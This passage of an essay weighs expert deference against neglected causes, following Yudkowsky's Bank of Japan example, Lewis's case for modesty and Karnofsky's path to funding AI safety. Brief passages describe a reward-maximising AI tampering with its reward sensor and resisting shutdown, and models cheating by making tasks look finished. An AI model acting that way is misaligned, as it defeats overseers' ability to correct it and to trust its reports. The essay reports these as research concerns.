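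Yudkowsky also gives a rough limit on how often people should expect to do better than the rest of the world. Over a lifetime, most people will find at most two subjects in which years of work would let them substantially improve on existing knowledge. About once a year, a person might combine other people's unconventional ideas into something better for their own use. He considers choosing a side in an existing dispute between experts far easier, like guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race instead of winning it yourself. Karnofsky's 2016 rule for funders similarly has them side with some of the experts in a divided field.

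### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky took one of those sides when he wrote that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know. Japan also had an ageing population and heavy regulation, and the bank's board would presumably understand monetary policy better than an AI researcher.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody who could correct the mistake stood to gain by correcting it. The bank alone controlled the money supply, and its governors received no bonus if the economy grew. Investors had already noticed the problem and lowered the price of Japanese shares, so an outsider couldn't profit from noticing it too. He took his view of the better policy from critics such as the economist Scott Sumner rather than working it out himself. Less than a month after the exchange with his friend, the bank set out to double the money supply under its new governor, Haruhiko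 Kuroda. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been trending down, then grew by 2.3%.

One reader of the chapter doubted that Japan had done so badly. Between 1992 and 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year in Japan and 2.0% in the United States, though a financial bubble may have raised the US figure. Japanese unemployment never went above 5.6%, and output per hour worked roughly tracked the average for rich countries. The reader was disputing that this was an obvious case of experts getting something wrong, not defending the bank's policy.

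The figures weaken the example, because much of Japan's slow growth came from having fewer workers, but they don't refute it. Over 15 years, growth of 1.4% instead of 2.0% leaves output per working-age adult about 8% lower, which is a lot of money in an economy of that size. A short burst of growth after a change of policy can't show how much of that difference came from monetary policy. The example is also less contrarian than it first appears. Yudkowsky later found that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank and that earlier governments had hinted that it should create more money.

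### The dispute over modesty

His friend's question was reasonable, but Yudkowsky thought many people moved from such questions to a bad general argument, which he called modest epistemology. It holds that if you disagree with established experts, they could make the same case against you, so you have no grounds for trusting your judgement over theirs. The software developer Hal Finney proposed an extreme version, which was to adopt the majority view on most issues unless there were very good reasons not to.

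The argument has some support in theory. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs cannot have common knowledge that they disagree, and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to weaker assumptions. Yudkowsky replied that ideal reasoners reach agreement because each of them uses all the available evidence, including evidence about who reasons well. Modesty, as he understood it, requires people to discard much of that evidence by treating themselves as average members of some broad class, such as people who think they reason well, and ignoring whatever sets them apart. The same rule would require people to believe there is about a one in three chance that they are asleep now, since dreamers often think they are awake.

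Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent two months preparing a lesson that his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise, and the lesson failed. After that, he hesitated to keep disagreeing with her once she had heard his reasons. Any outsider would have trusted him over her at the time, because he had the more impressive record as a teacher of reasoning.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Blind Empiricism*, also accepts that past results can be a better guide than a detailed plan. In one study, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. But predicting from past results requires past cases with similar causes, and when people disagree about which cases are similar, they have to examine the causes anyway. A donor considering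 a field that nobody has funded before has the same problem.

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a more careful rule than the one Yudkowsky attacked. Under this rule, your own conviction should count for no more than that of anyone equally well placed to judge, and for less than that of someone better placed. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who is just as competent and has the same evidence, is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should too, since the right answer doesn't depend on which of them you are. Averaging also reduces error. If people's mistakes are independent, the average of 100 estimates has about a tenth of the typical error of one.

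Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Academic economists may have political biases, but an amateur may share them and know less economics. This is a serious problem for inadequacy analysis, because showing that a system rewards the wrong things does not show that the critic's judgement is any better. Lewis advises someone with new evidence to publish it and see whether the experts change their minds.

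In the discussion below the essay, Lewis said that Yudkowsky's position requires experts to fail badly in a fairly large number of fields and outsiders to be able to tell reliably which fields those are. He found the book's two main examples "pretty weak", because the argument about Japan came from a recognised authority and the light treatment had a single patient. Yudkowsky had also admitted that he was wrong to endorse the science writer Gary Taubes's theories about obesity. Carl Shulman, another participant, credited Yudkowsky with some striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions are dysfunctional. A book of chosen examples cannot provide a fair test, which would need a full list of Yudkowsky's disagreements with experts and how each turned out.

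Lewis's method also has a weakness, which he acknowledges. Suppose Adam reports 80%, and Beatrice, whose own estimate is 40%, averages the two and reports 60%. Charlie, whose own estimate is also 40%, then averages it with the two reports he hears. He counts Adam's opinion one and a half times and reaches 60%, although the three original estimates average about 53%. A group of modest people can therefore settle on a view that few of them would have formed alone. The remedy is for people to report their own impression separately from the belief they reach after hearing others. Modesty also offers little guidance when no experts have studied the question, and a problem may be neglected precisely because no experts have studied it.

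The dispute matters less to a donor than it may seem, because Lewis separates what to believe from what to do. He accepts that it can be worth acting as if an unpopular idea were right in order to investigate it, while still believing that the experts are probably correct. Suppose a donor studies a $1 million project and estimates that it has a 60% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, but lowers that to 10% after taking experts' doubts into account. The project would still prevent 500 deaths on average, as many as the safe grant in Karnofsky's 2016 comparison. If success would prevent only 1,000 deaths, the average would be 600 by the donor's original estimate and 100 by the lower one, so the choice between the two grants would depend on who is right about modesty.

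## Was AI safety neglected?

Before 2015, many researchers were making AI systems more capable, but almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of giving such systems the goals people intend. Yudkowsky, one of the few who were, asks in *Inadequate Equilibria* whether he should have concluded that there was nothing useful to do, since academics would presumably have been doing it already. A donor can similarly reason that qualified people would be working on a problem if it were real and tractable, so their absence is evidence that it isn't. Karnofsky reasoned much like this for several years, then decided he had been wrong and made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy.

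### What Karnofsky made of the silence

Karnofsky first heard about the risk from advanced AI in 2007, from people who pointed him to Yudkowsky and MIRI. He accepted much of the basic argument. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible, it could be among the most important developments in history, and nothing guaranteed that its goals would match human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise did. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, he recalled treating this as the most important fact about MIRI.

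Karnofsky assumed that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of credentialed experts has studied it. MIRI's staff did not look to him like those experts. He thought the simplest explanation for the experts' silence was that they had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to engage.

When a wide range of people found an idea silly or "wacky", Karnofsky likewise expected the most qualified critics to have good reasons. MIRI's supporters accused him of rejecting whatever sounded absurd. He replied that he distrusted the combination of very unusual conclusions, short abstract arguments, and advocates with few practical achievements. People who succeed at difficult projects usually do so through repeated trial and adjustment, and he thought this taught them to notice problems that people miss when they reason only on paper. He suspected that his own liking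 for MIRI's style of argument was a weakness.

In 2011 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing objection. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses actions and carries them out to achieve a goal. He thought it might be a tool that gives people information and leaves them to act. None of the MIRI supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely, while his friends in technical fields often found the tool idea natural.

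In his long public criticism of MIRI in 2012, he made this argument and also cited the organisation's lack of endorsements and achievements. He rejected a claim he often heard from its supporters, that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. MIRI also rejected that reasoning.

### The dispute of early 2014

Karnofsky still gave weight to MIRI's lack of endorsements in emails he and colleagues exchanged in early 2014. He compared MIRI's case to a get-rich-quick scheme, which someone may be right to turn down even if they can't find the flaw, because sensible people seldom endorse such schemes. MIRI had been making important and novel claims for years, so he thought it should have won over some impressive experts by then. The technical people he had met through GiveWell thought its arguments were wrong.

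Muehlhauser agreed that outsiders had little reason to trust MIRI, but he described a circular problem. MIRI had few academic supporters, conventional credentials or peer-reviewed papers, so academics didn't take the subject seriously enough to study it. Their opinions were therefore snap judgements, and Yudkowsky could learn little from their disagreement with him.

Yudkowsky argued that anyone could see that no other visible group was trying to handle the problem. He also expected that the best causes with room for more money would lack the qualities that attract funding, and that some would scare donors off. Karnofsky denied that the gap was so easy to see, because he had too often thought an idea of his was neglected and then found well-placed people working on a smarter version of it. He had long pictured MIRI making the same mistake by starting work on a badly stated problem without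 looking for the people who understood it better.

By 2014 he thought that any such people must be extremely hard to find. He still bet that they existed, and guessed that they were at Google or in the US Defense Department, the American organisations he thought most likely to build human-level AI. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard for a donor to check because outsiders can't tell a secret team from no team. Someone who insisted on ruling out secret teams could never establish that a problem was neglected, but Karnofsky did not insist on this. He said his guess about unseen experts was no argument for inaction, and that MIRI was probably "onto something important" that called for some kind of action.

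Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were partly arguing about different things. AI safety could be neglected even if MIRI, its best-known organisation, was a poor place to give. Yudkowsky distinguished three claims: that a dangerous surge in machine intelligence was coming, that the world was not on track to handle it, and that MIRI could help. Karnofsky accepted that human-level AI might arrive within 50 years. He was less sure that it would transform the world, and least convinced by MIRI's specific view of the risks and of the skills needed to reduce them.

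### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them. Few seemed to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation to find out why. That June he wrote that the inactivity might reflect "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or might persist even though action could well help. He guessed the latter.

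*Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, tested that guess later in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it won much praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

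A conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded Karnofsky that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter, but it called in general terms for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and he did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, drew support from the letter whichever way the signatories meant it. If they were worried about losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they weren't, they had signed without thinking hard about it, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so. The second half of this argument is weaker, because careless signatures would show only that experts had not refuted the worry, not that it was correct.

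The better a search for counterarguments is, the more someone should change their mind when it finds none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Karnofsky began 80% confident that experts had strong objections. If his search had a 10% chance of missing such objections, finding none should lower his confidence to about 29%. If it had a 50% chance of missing them, his confidence should fall only to about 67%.

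His team did search widely. It interviewed three senior computer scientists in 2014, and in early 2016 it asked to speak with another 35 researchers, trying particularly to include sceptics. Twenty-five agreed, and the team met fewer strong sceptics than expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. But a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and some of the team's guides were close to the cause. For a fuller set of objections, the 2015 review referred readers to a collection by Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI to work for GiveWell. One of the team's two main scientific advisers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

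Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risks from AI combined technical and social questions, were not directly relevant to any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. As far as he knew, nobody had thought about them more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Highly successful machine learning researchers might not have had the time or inclination to think about them.

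Karnofsky relaxed his standard on expert support and gave more weight to whatever was attracting serious attention in the effective altruism movement. He also came to think that a simple, logical argument with a surprising conclusion deserved attention until somebody found a flaw. The AI case shows that his old rule about missing endorsements could fail badly, but not how often it fails. Karnofsky acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

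### The 2016 decision

When Karnofsky became convinced, he worried that he was too late. The events that had changed his mind might have changed other people's, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Any donor who waits for experts to support a cause faces this problem, because expert support also attracts other donors.

The figures in the 2015 review suggest that the gap was still open. MIRI had raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which also studied other risks, had an annual budget of about $1 million. The Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's gift, received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, roughly ten times the size of the gift. The applications showed that many researchers were willing to do the work if someone paid for it, although some of the proposals were surely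 weak, since researchers will apply for almost any money on offer. In Yudkowsky's model of academia, one funder can make a large difference when willing researchers lack money. Open Philanthropy added its own money to the programme.

In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same main title as the review, Karnofsky made the subject a major priority for that year. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years. The few organisations working on the risks had little contact with mainstream AI research, and he knew of no private funder on Musk's scale. Musk himself had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI lab.

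Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance, but he now believed there were technical problems worth studying. For example, a capable enough system that learns by maximising a reward signal might tamper with the sensor that measures its reward and resist being switched off, even if it had behaved well in every test. Few projects were ready to fund, so he mainly committed senior staff time that year. His main near-term aim was to get more technically skilled people thinking about the risks. He listed several ways he could be wrong, including that well-funded AI labs might do all the necessary work themselves and that his advisers and friends might form an echo chamber.

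### Was there useful work to do before 2015?

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the field of AI research gave people little incentive to engage with the risks, and Yudkowsky explained the earlier inactivity in much the same way a year later. If academics would have ignored alignment whether or not there was good work to do, their inactivity is almost no evidence of whether there was any. So Yudkowsky was right not to treat it as a reason to stop, and deciding whether the work was worth doing requires examining the work itself.

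In a July 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky described AI safety around 2016 as a frustrating field. AI systems were too weak for interesting experiments, so people theorised, raised awareness or recruited others. Open Philanthropy paid for alignment research, but he did not expect much from it, and the staff had little idea how their work was going. A researcher who wanted clear results had a good reason to choose another subject, even if they had no objection to the arguments about risk.

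The gap in 2015 was therefore real, but harder to fill than the lack of activity alone suggested. Early grants may have succeeded by training people who could do better work later, as Karnofsky intended, but nobody can observe how the field would have grown without the grants.

By 2025 Karnofsky thought the situation had reversed. Researchers can now train a model to misbehave and then test ways of correcting it. They can also study models that cheat by making a task look finished when it isn't. It apparently helps somewhat to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, and then tell it the opposite in real use. That way, the training doesn't reward the model for disobeying instructions. Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted someone to take on, and said of alignment research that "we should just shovel people into it, shovel money into it".

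Karnofsky is no longer a neutral judge. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policies (Fortune, 2025), and he is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. He said in the interview that nobody would see him as independent wherever he worked. His list of projects is easier to check than his opinion of Anthropic, because outside researchers can judge whether each project is useful and whether anyone is doing it.

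### Neglected compared with what?

Funding has grown a great deal. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, an online profile that does not come from the funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given about $336 million to AI safety since 2014, including about $50 million in 2024. In 2015, the two institutes' budgets and one year of Musk's three-year gift totaled less than $6 million. Even if the profile's figures are somewhat off, a single funder now spends several times what those sources provided together. AI companies, government institutes and the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI) also pay for safety work.

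Safety work still looks small compared with AI development. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in early 2025 and about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, though a valuation is only a rough guide to the money available for building AI systems. Companies' safety spending is also hard to separate from their other spending, because a model that cheats less is a better product. Companies will probably pay for such work without donors' help. They have less reason to pay for research that would slow them down, and they can't provide independent checks on themselves. A low ratio of safety spending to development spending is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a list of useful projects that no company will fund.

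Karnofsky thinks far too little effort goes into AI safety for the size of the problem. Asked to rate humanity's handling of advanced AI from 0 to 10, he said "pretty close to a 0". But he doubts that money translates simply into safety, since a single project may be barely more likely to help than to harm. A policy that makes AI systems easier to control, for example, may also concentrate power in the wrong hands. He expects a large increase in safety work across the board to be a better bet than any one project, because some of the errors would cancel out. If 1,000 equally important projects each had an independent 51% chance of helping and otherwise did harm, the chance that more would help than harm is about 73%. Real projects share assumptions and make the same mistakes, so the benefit of having many of them would be smaller.

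Whether a small donor should give is a separate question, because a cause can need billions of dollars while one more small gift adds little. People in effective altruism argued about this in 2021, when large donors had committed about $50 billion to the movement's causes. Sceptics asked why a small donor should trust a project that Open Philanthropy had passed over, or give to one it already supported. Benjamin Todd argued in *Despite billions of extra funding* that small gifts still did a lot of good.

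A hypothetical example shows how Todd could be right. Suppose the best $100 million of projects produce 10 units of good per dollar and the next $400 million produce 3. If large funders provide $150 million, their money produces an average of 7.7 units per dollar. A newcomer's $1,000 will produce only 3 per dollar, the same as the large funders' last dollar. The sceptics are right only if the large funders have enough money to pay for everything worthwhile, or would cut their grants by the amount of the newcomer's gift and leave that money unspent.

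Anthropic's listing could change these sums. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be more than three times the profile's figure for all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2014. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reports that the company also plans to put at least 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund. With sums this large, a few unusual donors could close the gap, a possibility Karnofsky raised in 2013.

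Nobody knows how much of the money will arrive or where it will go. Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable in its filing. Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge, the fund and the company's matching of employees' gifts all depend on the share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money.

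The source of the money also matters. Karnofsky said in 2025 that the case for donating to AI safety was getting stronger, partly because it had become awkward for one or a few very large funders to cover everything. As an example of a possible conflict of interest, he cited Open Philanthropy's connection to him and his own connection to Anthropic. Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff would create a more serious conflict for any organisation that tests or criticises the company's models. Such an organisation may have to refuse them, and would then still need donors with no stake in an AI company, even if the rest of the field were well funded.
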